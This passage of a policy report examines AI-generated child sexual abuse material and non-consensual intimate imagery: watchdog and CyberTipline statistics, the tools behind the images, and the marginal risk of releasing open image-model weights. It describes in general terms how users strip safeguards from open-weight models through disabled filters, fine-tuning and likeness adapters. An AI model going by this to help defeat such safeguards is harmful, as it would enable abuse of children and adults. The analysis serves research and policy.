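| **Open** | Stable Diffusion 2.x and FLUX.2: few sexual variants of the former, and fewer failures than rivals for the latter in tests. Weak evidence | Stable Diffusion 1.x: over 37,000 variants tagged as sexual on one platform. Good evidence |

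The evidence is good for both poorly safeguarded groups, whose results outsiders could see and count. They counted altered models for one group and pictures for the other, so the figures do not show which group did more harm. The evidence is only moderate for closed services with serious safeguards, partly because abusers had an easier option for most of the time DALL-E 2 was available. Microsoft's Designer, which also belongs in this group, let some images through.

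Among closed services, the contrast between DALL-E 2 and Grok suggests that safeguards made an enormous difference. Open-weight image models offer no contrast as clear. The evidence is weakest for well-safeguarded open-weight models, the case that matters most to a developer deciding whether to publish. Stable Diffusion 2.x had to compete with its unfiltered predecessor, and the tests of FLUX.2 left out fine-tuning.

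## Counting abuse imagery and tracing it to its tools

Researchers could count the variants on Civitai and the pictures Grok posted because both were public. Much abuse imagery never appears in public, and the best-known statistics on it come from watchdogs and tip lines whose data cover only part of it. News reports often treat four counts as one: the images people make, the images a watchdog finds, the reports companies file, and the people the images harm.

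A watchdog's count can change even when people make the same number of images. Suppose people make M images in a year, the watchdog comes across a share s of them, and its analysts recognise a share d of those as AI-generated. The published count is then

F = M × s × d

and outsiders know only F. In 2025 the count kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) rose by 14%. That would happen if M had doubled while s × d fell by 43%. It would also happen if M had stayed the same and the analysts had searched in more productive places.

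### Images the Internet Watch Foundation found

The foundation's analysts search for CSAM online and assess what the public reports to them. Their headline totals include only AI-generated imagery realistic enough for British law to treat it like a photograph, which excludes cartoons and other plainly artificial pictures. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025.

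In October 2026 the foundation announced that it had counted 6,310 still images in the first half of the year, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the matching number for 2025 as 4,512. The 2025 total of 8,029 is higher because it was not limited to still images.

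| Period | Reports with realistic AI imagery | Still images | Videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,050 | 13 | 7,063 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 |
| January to June 2026 | not given | 6,310 | not given | not given |

The 2024 total comes from IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and subtracting the 13 videos gives the number of still images. For 2025, the still-image count comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and the video count from its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. IWF's publications differ slightly. A two-year total of 15,036 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies 7,007 items for 2024, and the 4,512 in the October comparison is 74 below the number in the table. Neither difference affects the trend.

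The count of still images fell by about 35% in 2025, and all of that year's growth came from video. The Internet Watch Foundation suggests that offenders may have moved from stills to video as open-weight video generators became available. Its analysts say they have seen this happen, but they do not record it.

The table could also mean that a few very large collections inflated the 2024 total of still images, and that people did not make fewer stills in 2025. One report can concern a web page with hundreds of pictures, and the average number of stills per report fell from about 37 to 9 while the number of reports rose by 154%. The foundation cautions that its totals depend on where analysts look, and the 2024 figures leave out a separate study it made of one dark-web forum.

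More realistic pictures could also have lowered the count. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) record an image as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata, information stored in the file with the picture, suggests it. They used to notice a glossy, airbrushed look as well, but by 2025 many generated pictures were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. The IWF says its experts can often tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never took place. A realistic fake of a child they do not know could easily end up among the nearly 445,000 images that the IWF did not classify as AI-generated in 2025. If just 1% of those were generated, the year's count of AI stills would nearly double.

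The growth in video is better established, although the widely quoted 260-fold increase is not very informative because it starts from only 13 videos. Analysts saw their first AI-generated abuse videos in early 2024, and these were mostly existing pornography with a child's face put in. By 2025, AI-generated videos made up more than 5% of the criminal videos the foundation assessed, while AI-generated stills made up 1% of the criminal images.

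The comparison with 2025 also makes the recent rise in stills look steeper than it is, because 2025 was a low year. In the first half of 2026, analysts found stills at about 2.8 times the average rate for 2025 and 1.8 times the rate for 2024, which is still a large increase. The period included the last days of Grok's surge, but the published totals do not show whether Grok's pictures are among the 6,310. The outside estimate of 23,000 Grok images that probably showed children, made in eleven days, is nearly three times the foundation's count for all of 2025. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that a watchdog may see only a small share of the images produced.

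### Reports to the CyberTipline

By law, American companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, though most of the 2025 reports did not involve generated images.

Amazon alone filed 1,098,047 of these reports. Before training its own models, it scanned billions of pictures and videos from the public web, and its software reported anything that looked like a match for CSAM. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other 99.6% as false alarms. Other companies reported over 12,000 more finds in training data. About three-quarters of the 2025 total came from checks on training data, whose results depend on what is on the web and how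 loosely a company has set its scanner.

Much of the confusion about how many reports involve AI-generated abuse imagery came from a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explained in January 2026 that companies ticked it for newly generated images, written requests, old abuse photographs that a user had tried to upload, and photographs found in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times had reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those, and told Bloomberg six months later that none involved AI-generated material. At least 78% of the reports were therefore not about AI-generated images. By then a press release for a Senate bill had cited the article as evidence that AI-generated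 material was spreading at an alarming rate.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, and that NCMEC had learned of the false alarms only the week before. Pfefferkorn faulted both organisations, because Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences and NCMEC designs the reporting form. The misreading also affected coverage of the courts, as when NBC News contrasted 36 American criminal cases with the number of reports about AI-made CSAM, which someone it quoted put at half a million in six months. The cases would still be few compared with the correct number of reports, but the gap is several times smaller than it looked.

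NCMEC has since changed its total for 2025 to "more than 400,000", roughly the earlier total minus the reports Amazon withdrew. Its earlier breakdown, which left out Amazon's training-data reports, shows that the other reports are varied, and each number is a minimum.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool, or altering one, without a written request | 145,000 |
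| A connection with AI that the company did not explain | 133,000 |
| A user trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a request | 30,000 |
| Abuse images found in training data | 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, which leaves some 70,000 of the revised total without a category. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that more than 182,000 reports involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. That number matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four-fifths of it comes from the top row. Many of these people were certainly trying to commit a crime. But the number of images could be far lower than 182,000, because an upload that a service blocks produces a report and no new image, or it could be higher, because one report can contain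 many files. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which covered the revised total in November, warned that the reports do not represent separate victims or images.

The 2024 figure may have a similar flaw. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the same box on them, those reports make up nearly half of the 67,000.

A better measure of generated images is the number of files that NCMEC's own staff labelled as AI-generated, which was more than 158,000 between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies labelled just over 11,000 in the same period, although the form had let them do so since October 2023. But the staff count covers only submitted files, and it may include copies, since fewer than half of all the images companies sent in 2025 were unique.

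Amazon says it has greatly reduced its false alarms in 2026 and will add usable details to its reports. NCMEC saw improvements from Amazon and xAI early in the year. The total for 2026 could therefore be well below the original 1.5 million even if more people are generating CSAM.

### People harmed

Counts of victims are far smaller than counts of images. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators identified as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. The true number of victims must be higher, because identifying a child takes an investigation and some children never learn that the images exist.

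In Britain, under-18s can ask Report Remove to take down sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counted 420 reports in which the child thought the image was fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of the 420, compared with 221 in all of 2025. "Fake" here also includes ordinary photo editing, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service. Even so, these reports measure harm more directly than counts of files do, because they come from real children who asked for help.

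Surveys could in principle reach victims who never contact anyone, but the recent ones that the Internet Watch Foundation cites measure how many people are worried, not how many have been victims. In one by the British youth organisation Girlguiding, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 were concerned that someone might use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them. The UK Safer Internet Centre found similar fears among 60% of young people in 2026. A 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection did question survivors of recorded abuse, but it predates the new generators, which can now produce further images of the same people. Nearly 70% of the survivors lived in constant fear that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% had already been recognised.

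Individual cases show most clearly who is involved. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of undressing apps, and 11 boys helped make or circulate the images. In South Korea in 2024, organised groups on Telegram spread thousands of sexual fakes of people at more than 200 schools and universities and in the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and over 80% of those the police arrested were teenagers.

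Counting images can draw attention to different offenders than counting victims does, and perhaps to different tools. IWF analysts sometimes find large sets of images that all show the same child. Such a set can add hundreds of images to a watchdog's total but only one victim. A schoolboy who makes one picture of each of a dozen classmates barely affects the image count but harms twelve people.

All these series concern children. A similar count of NCII would be much harder to make, because the images do not show consent.

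### Which tools produced the images

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models, its term for open-weight ones, "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM". It bases this mainly on what its analysts see in online forums, where some offenders warn each other against cloud services. The models that people share there are stronger evidence than their comments. In one dark-web forum that analysts examined in December 2025, members could choose from 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims or child actors. Some discussions for exchanging models had tens of thousands of views. These models are adapters, which work only with the weights of a base model, so their popularity is direct evidence that many forum users run open-weight generators.

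The pictures fit this account. IWF analysts say that many come from people with powerful hardware and elaborate methods that can take months to learn, which suggests they run models on their own machines. The analysts also report that offenders began using several open-weight video generators as soon as developers released them in 2025, the year the number of videos jumped. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because closed video generators were also available.

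An image file's metadata sometimes shows which model, software and adapters its maker used. But people can remove it, and those most careful to hide are presumably the most likely to do so. In its annual data, the IWF sorts images by severity and by the sex and apparent age of the child, but not by the tool used to make them. A count of the images whose metadata identifies a tool would be incomplete but still useful.

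Court cases can also help trace imagery to its tools, since police who seize a computer can see which programs are on it. The 36 cases that NBC News found came from 22 states over three years, and several defendants allegedly had thousands of AI-generated images. But a count of cases doesn't show how often each tool appears in them, and people who get caught may use different tools from those who don't. Police forces could cheaply collect better data by recording, in a standard format, which generators and adapters are on each device they seize.

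Undressing apps are the least understood tools, and their operators have good reason to hide which models they use. They also have reason to run altered open-weight models, because a closed service could notice their requests and cut them off. But the group that Microsoft sued had sold access to a closed service through stolen accounts, so an undressing app does not necessarily run on open weights. These apps matter a good deal for the number of victims because schoolchildren tend to use them.

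In the first half of 2025 OpenAI, which runs a closed service, filed 75,000 of the AI-related reports to the CyberTipline, more than any company except Amazon. This does not necessarily contradict the IWF, because OpenAI may check more carefully than others. The company says it tries to detect and block sexual requests involving minors, bans the accounts responsible, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. Someone who runs a model at home has no operator to report them, however many images they make.

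Other traces are also easier to find for closed services. Amazon puts an invisible watermark in every picture its image models make, so an investigator could tie the picture to Amazon. A user of an open-weight model controls the software and can remove the step that adds a watermark. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM.

Neither source is a representative sample of offenders. Analysts who monitor dark-web forums mostly see people who avoid closed services, while the CyberTipline gets most of its reports from companies, which can report only what happens on their own systems. Combining the two would not fix this, because both miss people who use a model at home and share nothing. The IWF acknowledges that it cannot see files on offline devices or in encrypted networks.

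OpenAI introduced a classifier for investigators in November 2026. Software that reliably separated generated images from photographs would save police time, but tracing an image to a particular model is a separate task.

### How much the evidence supports

There is good evidence that more AI-generated CSAM is online now than in 2023. The IWF's reports of realistic imagery rose from 42 that year to 491 in 2025, and its analysts have described the material spreading and improving throughout. There is also good evidence that committed offenders in dark-web communities use and share open-weight models, and that most of the 1.5 million American reports for 2025 did not concern generated images.

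Open-weight models plausibly produced most of the AI-generated CSAM that watchdogs had found by the end of 2025. The forum evidence supports this and no published count contradicts it, but nobody has traced a representative sample of images to the tools that made them. The same claim about 2026 is less certain after Grok. Most undressing apps plausibly run on open-weight models too, though this is inferred more from the operators' incentives than from inspection of the apps.

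Nobody knows how many abuse images people make, what share comes from each tool, or how many people the images harm. The uncertainty is greatest for images of adults and for images that never leave the maker's computer.

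## How much harm open release added

Even a complete count of abuse images, with the tool behind each one, would not show how much harm came from publishing model weights. Some people who made sexual images with Stable Diffusion would otherwise have used face-swapping software, and others would have found a closed service that let their requests through. Open release is responsible only for the harm that would not have happened without it. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, and define it as the added risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or with technologies that already existed. As a formula:

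ΔH = H(open) − H(alternative)

H(open) is the harm that occurred, and H(alternative) is the harm that would have occurred if developers had done something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 100,000 abusive images with open-weight models in a year, and would have made 60,000 with other tools if open-weight models had not existed. Open release then added 40,000 images, and somewhat more harm besides if the other tools' images would have been less convincing.

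Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred under an alternative to open release, so any estimate of marginal risk rests on a judgment about what people would have done instead. The estimate also depends on which alternative is chosen, and open release looks much worse compared with DALL-E 2 than with Grok in January 2026.

### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open-weight models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

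They did this analysis themselves for NCII. For CSAM, they graded an existing study, *Generative ML and CSAM* by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), and the right-hand column below follows their summary of it.

| Step | NCII | CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who target people they know and public figures | Hobbyist groups and forums for sharing CSAM |
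| Existing risk | Photo editing and face-swapping were already common | Under 1% of the CSAM on such forums was photorealistic and computer-generated |
| Existing defences | Platforms can limit distribution, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns of known images | Laws, and databases of known images |
| Evidence of added risk | Variants tailored to one person, which non-experts can use; several documented incidents | Most computer-generated CSAM came from Stable Diffusion models |
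| Ease of defence | Hard for base models; feasible for variants made for abuse | Cleaner training data, lasting watermarks and new laws, all with shortcomings |
| Assumptions | People will go on misusing models already released, often on small or encrypted platforms | Better models will raise the risk; the law on generated images is unsettled |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models pose "considerable marginal risk at present" for NCII, and that plausible defences seem hard. They graded seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and only the CSAM study fully addressed all six steps. The NCII study, a 2023 report by Lakatos on undressing sites, documented tens of millions of visitors and linked the growth to open-weight models. But it did not compare those models with closed ones or with photo editing, or examine existing defences.

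Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff addressed every step but did not measure the added harm. Their baseline of under 1% is also imperfect. They published it in 2023, when Stable Diffusion was already in use, so it probably includes some images made with it. If so, the share before the release was even smaller, which strengthens their case.

Existing defences against CSAM were particularly weak against generated images. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so they still work against AI-written fraud. But platforms had built their detection, the main defence against CSAM, around the recirculation of known images, according to Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor's co-lead author, told Tech Brew (2024) that police capacity would not grow tenfold to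 match the increase in images either.

On ease of defence, Kapoor and colleagues noted that many image generators run on a phone or laptop, and judged that nobody could stop the base models from spreading. They thought a crackdown on variants made for non-consensual intimate imagery was "feasible and warranted". Civitai's later ban on models that reproduce real people's likenesses partly supports this, since users re-uploaded only about a seventh as many as the site had hosted.

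### If nobody had published the weights

The simplest comparison is with a world without open-weight image generators. The difference depends on whether only Stability AI had withheld its model weights or every developer had.

If Stability AI alone had held back, someone else might soon have published a similar model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, collected estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones for its 2024 review of open-weight models. One commenter quoted in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* put the gap at about a year and a half, and another at six months to a year. Stability AI said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. A gap of 6 to 28 months after DALL-E 2's release in April 2022 would put a comparable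 open-weight generator between October 2022 and August 2024. On those estimates, Stability AI would have delayed such a model by between two months and two years if it had held back.

These estimates mostly concern language models, and Stability AI had an interest in presenting open rivals as inevitable. But the cost of training suggests a short gap. At the rental price that Kapoor and colleagues quote for early 2024, the 150,000 hours of computing used to train Stable Diffusion would cost about $270,000. They estimate that Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models from Meta, cost around $6 million. Many companies and some universities could have paid to train an image generator.

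If no developer had released an image generator openly, abusers would have had only older tools and closed services. For NCII, the older tools were a fair substitute. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* notes that today's realism used to take considerable skill and time, but the popularity of the older Telegram service shows that many people accepted less realistic images. By 2026, abusers could also use Grok, a closed service.

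People who wanted CSAM had worse alternatives to open models than people who wanted NCII. According to NTIA, synthetic CSAM had previously been mostly unrealistic, such as anime-style drawings. Committed offenders are also the group most wary of closed services. Open release therefore probably accounts for a larger share of realistic AI-generated CSAM than of NCII, though no one has measured either share.

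Getting every developer to hold back would have required cooperation between countries. NTIA warned in *Policy Approaches* that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them. The problem has grown since. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin is writing about general-purpose models, but the video generators that people most often adapt for sexual content on Civitai also come from a Chinese company, Alibaba.

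### If the release had come two years later

Suppose that no comparable model had appeared until August 2024. The benefit would depend on why abuse grew after 2022. If it grew because communities needed time to form, build tools and train variants, a delay would have shifted the whole curve:

H(delay, t) = H(open, t − 2)

If abuse grew because users needed time to gain practice and build places to share images, a two-year delay in open release would have kept 2025 at about the 2023 level. The Internet Watch Foundation would have recorded about 42 reports of realistic AI-generated imagery that year instead of 491. If abuse grew because the models improved, and developers had kept improving them privately during the delay, abuse would have caught up soon after the release. The jump in celebrity variants after FLUX suggests that quality mattered, but the uploaders already had two years of practice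 and a website to post on. Both probably contributed, in which case a delay would have prevented a good deal of harm before 2024 and less and less afterwards.

Legislators and platforms might also have used the two years to prepare, though probably not well, because most of the laws on AI-generated imagery came after abuse was widespread and Civitai changed its rules only under pressure. NTIA's *Background* makes the more general point that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may emerge only after the model is released.

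Delays are also hard to enforce. Stability AI's plan to vet downloaders failed when somebody leaked the weights, and Kapoor and colleagues recount that Meta's LLaMA language model also leaked in March 2023, when Meta offered it to researchers. OpenAI had more success in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Unlike Meta, which depended on many outside researchers not to share the weights, OpenAI kept the larger versions to itself until it was ready to release them.

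### If the first release had used filtered data

Stability AI could also have published Stable Diffusion on schedule but trained it without sexual images. In August 2022, unlike when version 2.0 came out, users would have had no unfiltered model to fall back on.

That would probably have held back many casual users, though not people willing to fine-tune. The benefit might have lasted only until someone shared a variant with the missing content added or a rival met the demand with an unfiltered model.

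Even so, filtering looks like the best of the three alternatives for a single developer. Most lawful users would have lost little, and it required no agreement with other companies or governments.

### The American review of 2024

President Biden had requested NTIA's review in an executive order on "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could threaten security. The order's definition covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.

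NTIA found that open-weight models increased the risk of CSAM and NCII over both closed models and older technology, because they allow such material to be produced faster and in greater volume. It also acknowledged a counterexample, the fake images of a famous singer that spread in early 2024, which came from a closed model. NTIA was less sure about other social harms, writing that current open-weight models might not make political deepfakes substantially worse and that the evidence on disinformation was mixed.

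NTIA nonetheless advised against restricting weights for now. It argued that restrictions could slow research on safety and bias, reduce outside scrutiny, and push investment and talent into more permissive countries. Some commenters thought restrictions would also violate the constitutional right to free speech. Above all, NTIA thought there was too little evidence to predict what future models would do. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the ability to act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy highlights NTIA's test for intervening, which is that marginal risks should "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits.

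A rule aimed at the most powerful models would also have missed the ones people were using to make abuse imagery, because they were too small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the threshold, and NTIA knew of no open-weight image generator above 10 billion. Lowering the threshold enough to include these models would also have covered a large number of harmless ones.

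NTIA's definition of marginal risk includes a harm only if it is greater with dual-use foundation models than with smaller AI models. Abuse imagery from a model of 860 million parameters does not meet that condition, even though NTIA said elsewhere in the review that such imagery increases marginal risk. The definition suited the question in the executive order, but it meant that the best-documented harm from open release had little bearing on the recommendation. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much harm an image generator can do.

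### US policy since the review

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new one, which allows the government to examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. The White House showed companies a testing framework on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the next day, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework exempts American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), developers are to submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and submission is voluntary. Open-weight models could come under review later if their abilities increase sharply.

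Outsiders cannot check the framework's details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published it, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. On the reported terms, the framework would not cover image generators, open or closed, because its tests concern cyberattacks.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, has urged lawmakers to keep open-weight AI models available, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2 December 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

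### What open image models are good for

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which publishes open-weight language models, is a leading advocate of openness and a co-author of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. In June 2026 she called CSAM the only example she knew of where closed models are clearly safer, which is a significant concession. But as the Grok case showed, a closed model is safer only if its operator tries to make it so.

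Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh added risk against added benefit, so conceding the point does not settle whether open release was a mistake. Benefits, like harms, need to be compared with what was possible without open release. For example, an artist who could have made the same picture with DALL-E 2 gained little from Stable Diffusion.

Open weights mostly add control. Artists can train a model on their own style, work without sending unpublished pictures to a company, and avoid paying for each image. NTIA also lists as beneficiaries small businesses that could not afford a closed service and researchers who test models for bias. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) list independence from any one supplier as another benefit in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. About two-thirds of the Stable Diffusion 1.x variants that Kamachee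 and colleagues counted had no sexual tag, so most were apparently made for other purposes, even if some of those copied real people's faces.

Open release also helps scientific research. Nobody can repeat experiments on a closed model after the company retires it, as OpenAI has done with DALL-E 2. Much of the research on concept erasure and immunisation used copies of Stable Diffusion, because researchers can't alter the weights of a model they don't have. This benefit is partly circular, since some of that work tries to repair damage that open release did, but its methods may help with later models.

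Kapoor and colleagues found the economic benefits largely undocumented, so nobody can put a reliable figure on them to compare with the harm. Even with good figures, a simple total would hide who gains and who loses. Artists and companies get most of the benefit, while the women and children in the images get none of it and never agreed to the risk. That is a reason to give the harm more weight than a simple total would. The benefits are a strong reason not to ban open image models completely, but only a weak reason not to filter their training data, because a filtered model keeps most of the benefits.

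### Many small increases

A policy that judges each release only by its marginal risk can allow a large increase in harm through a series of small ones. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises harm by 8% over what earlier models already allow. A government that tolerates any increase under 10% would approve all ten, and harm would end up at 1.08¹⁰, or about 2.16 times its original level.

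NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another, but its definition of marginal risk counts only the risk that a future model adds beyond that of models already released. Successive developers can therefore each truthfully report a small marginal risk, as long as each model is only slightly more useful to abusers than the last.

Measuring every release against a fixed starting point, such as early 2022, would show the total harm, but the tenth developer would then be blamed for harm that the first nine had made possible. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A company deciding about one model needs to know what that model would add today. A government writing a rule for all models needs to compare a future with the rule to one without it, which means counting all the releases the rule would affect.

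*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be fully released, those in the yellow zone get a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends release of those in the red zone. The framework warns that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and asks developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. It also sets a lower threshold for danger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

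Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework would need changes to cover a case like Stable Diffusion. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI, but not sexual abuse imagery. It also bases the amount of testing on how a model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below them. Abusers wanted Stable Diffusion because they could alter it and nobody was monitoring its use, so it did not have to draw better than DALL-E 2 to do more harm.

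## The argument from this case to more dangerous capabilities

Within two months of Stable Diffusion's release, a member of the US Congress was citing it as a warning about other kinds of AI. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards.
2. People did remove safeguards from image generators, and they shared the results.
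3. Closed services prevented much of the same abuse.
4. Open release therefore added harm.
5. Models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons resemble image generators in the respects that matter.
6. Openly releasing those models will therefore add harm at least as grave.

The evidence supports the first four steps, with qualifications. Users can immediately switch off a detachable filter, and fine-tuning undoes most suppression built into the weights, though this sometimes takes effort. People shared tens of thousands of altered models, but many of these added a person's likeness and did not remove any safeguards. Closed services prevented abuse when their operators tried to, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2 and xAI largely failed to do with Grok. Open release very probably increased harm, but nobody has measured by how much.

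The argument then depends on the similarity claimed in step 5. Even a close similarity would not show that the harm would be "at least as grave", because two technologies can escape their developers' control in the same way and do very different amounts of damage.

### Who argues this way and who disagrees

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the national security adviser and the White House science office about Stable Diffusion. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, she compared AI models with nuclear materials, which can generate energy or lead to "horrible atrocities". She asked the government to consider export controls on unsafe models, though her immediate concern was models similar to Stable Diffusion. She extended the argument to biology in a second letter on 18 October. According to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo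 sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*, she warned that people could easily redirect drug discovery models to design lethal molecules.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley applied the image case to a language model in June 2023, after Meta's LLaMA leaked. In a letter to Meta (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023), they cited sexual fakes made with Stable Diffusion and wrote that it was easy to imagine spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA. They granted that openness helps research and competition, and that people had also misused ChatGPT, a closed service, for malware and fraud. But they thought operators could update and control closed models more effectively, "at least at this stage". They also misreported a figure, writing that women feature in 96% of the Stable Diffusion fakes. Their footnote cites an article about deepfake videos, whose headline gives 96% as the share that is pornographic.

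Seger and colleagues make the most careful version of the argument. They use Stable Diffusion's filter to show that safeguards on released weights can fail, and separate evidence about biology and hacking to show that the stakes could be extreme. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. Their case for the danger does not depend on image abuse, so a reader who rejects the comparison loses an example but can still accept most of the argument.

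Kamachee and colleagues make a much smaller leap, from image generators to video generators. This comparison is easy to accept because the same communities use the same platforms to harm the same kinds of people, and the pattern did repeat with video. The researchers do not conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good overall.

Critics object to different parts of the argument. Ryan Khurana, who worked for a generative AI company, replied to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), comparing Stable Diffusion with Photoshop and the internet. Khurana argued that the law should punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool instead of restricting the tool in advance. In R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called open source an "easy target" for politicians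 and for companies that sell closed software. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

Kapoor and colleagues challenge this analogy. They applied the same six-step analysis to NCII and to automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They judged the marginal risk considerable for NCII and low for the vulnerability searches, even though open-weight models have the same five properties in both cases. If they are right, openness alone does not determine how much harm a release adds.

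A critic of the argument can also accept that open release will add grave harm and still oppose a ban. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, summarizes a similar argument that doesn't use the image case. It holds that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would want to carry them out, and that the only solution is to keep such models from spreading. Toner finds the account of the danger basically right but thinks that a serious attempt to stop the spread would fail and would damage freedom. Her summary also includes an assumption that the argument from images leaves unstated, which is that enough people want to do the harm.

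The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds to comparisons with nuclear technology such as Eshoo's. Governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas model weights are a file that anyone can copy.

### What carries over from image generators

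Nobody can recall published weights, whatever the model does, but governments can still act against a closed model. On 12 June 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Congressman Liccardo (2026), the US Commerce Department issued an export-control notice covering models from the AI company Anthropic. A news report on the office's website describes the controls as essentially forcing two models, Mythos and Fable, offline. Eshoo had wanted to use export controls on open releases, but they cannot remove copies already on people's computers.

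Developers can publish a safer version later, but Seger and colleagues point out that users have less reason to install it than an ordinary software update. An ordinary update protects the user, while a safety update to an AI model often removes something the model could do. The people who most want the dangerous ability will therefore keep the old version, whether they want to make sexual images or malware.

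Developers also cannot see what people do with a model that runs on their own machines. How much this matters depends on what a developer could learn by watching. A request for a sexual image of a child has no innocent explanation, so a closed service can refuse it and report the user. But Kapoor and colleagues note that searching software for weaknesses is not necessarily misuse, because defenders do it too. A closed service may be unable to tell an attacker from a security team even if it sees every request. Closed services may therefore have a smaller advantage over open models in cybersecurity than they had with images.

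One skilled person can still do the difficult work for many others. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. They warn that a team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to run. Seger and colleagues estimate that a graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to fine-tune a model, so people who can do this are not rare.

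But sharing a file passes on only what the file contains. An adapter that reproduced someone's face gave a user nearly everything needed to make abuse imagery, while a biology model with its safeguards removed would not give a user the laboratory skill of the person who removed them.

### What needs separate evidence

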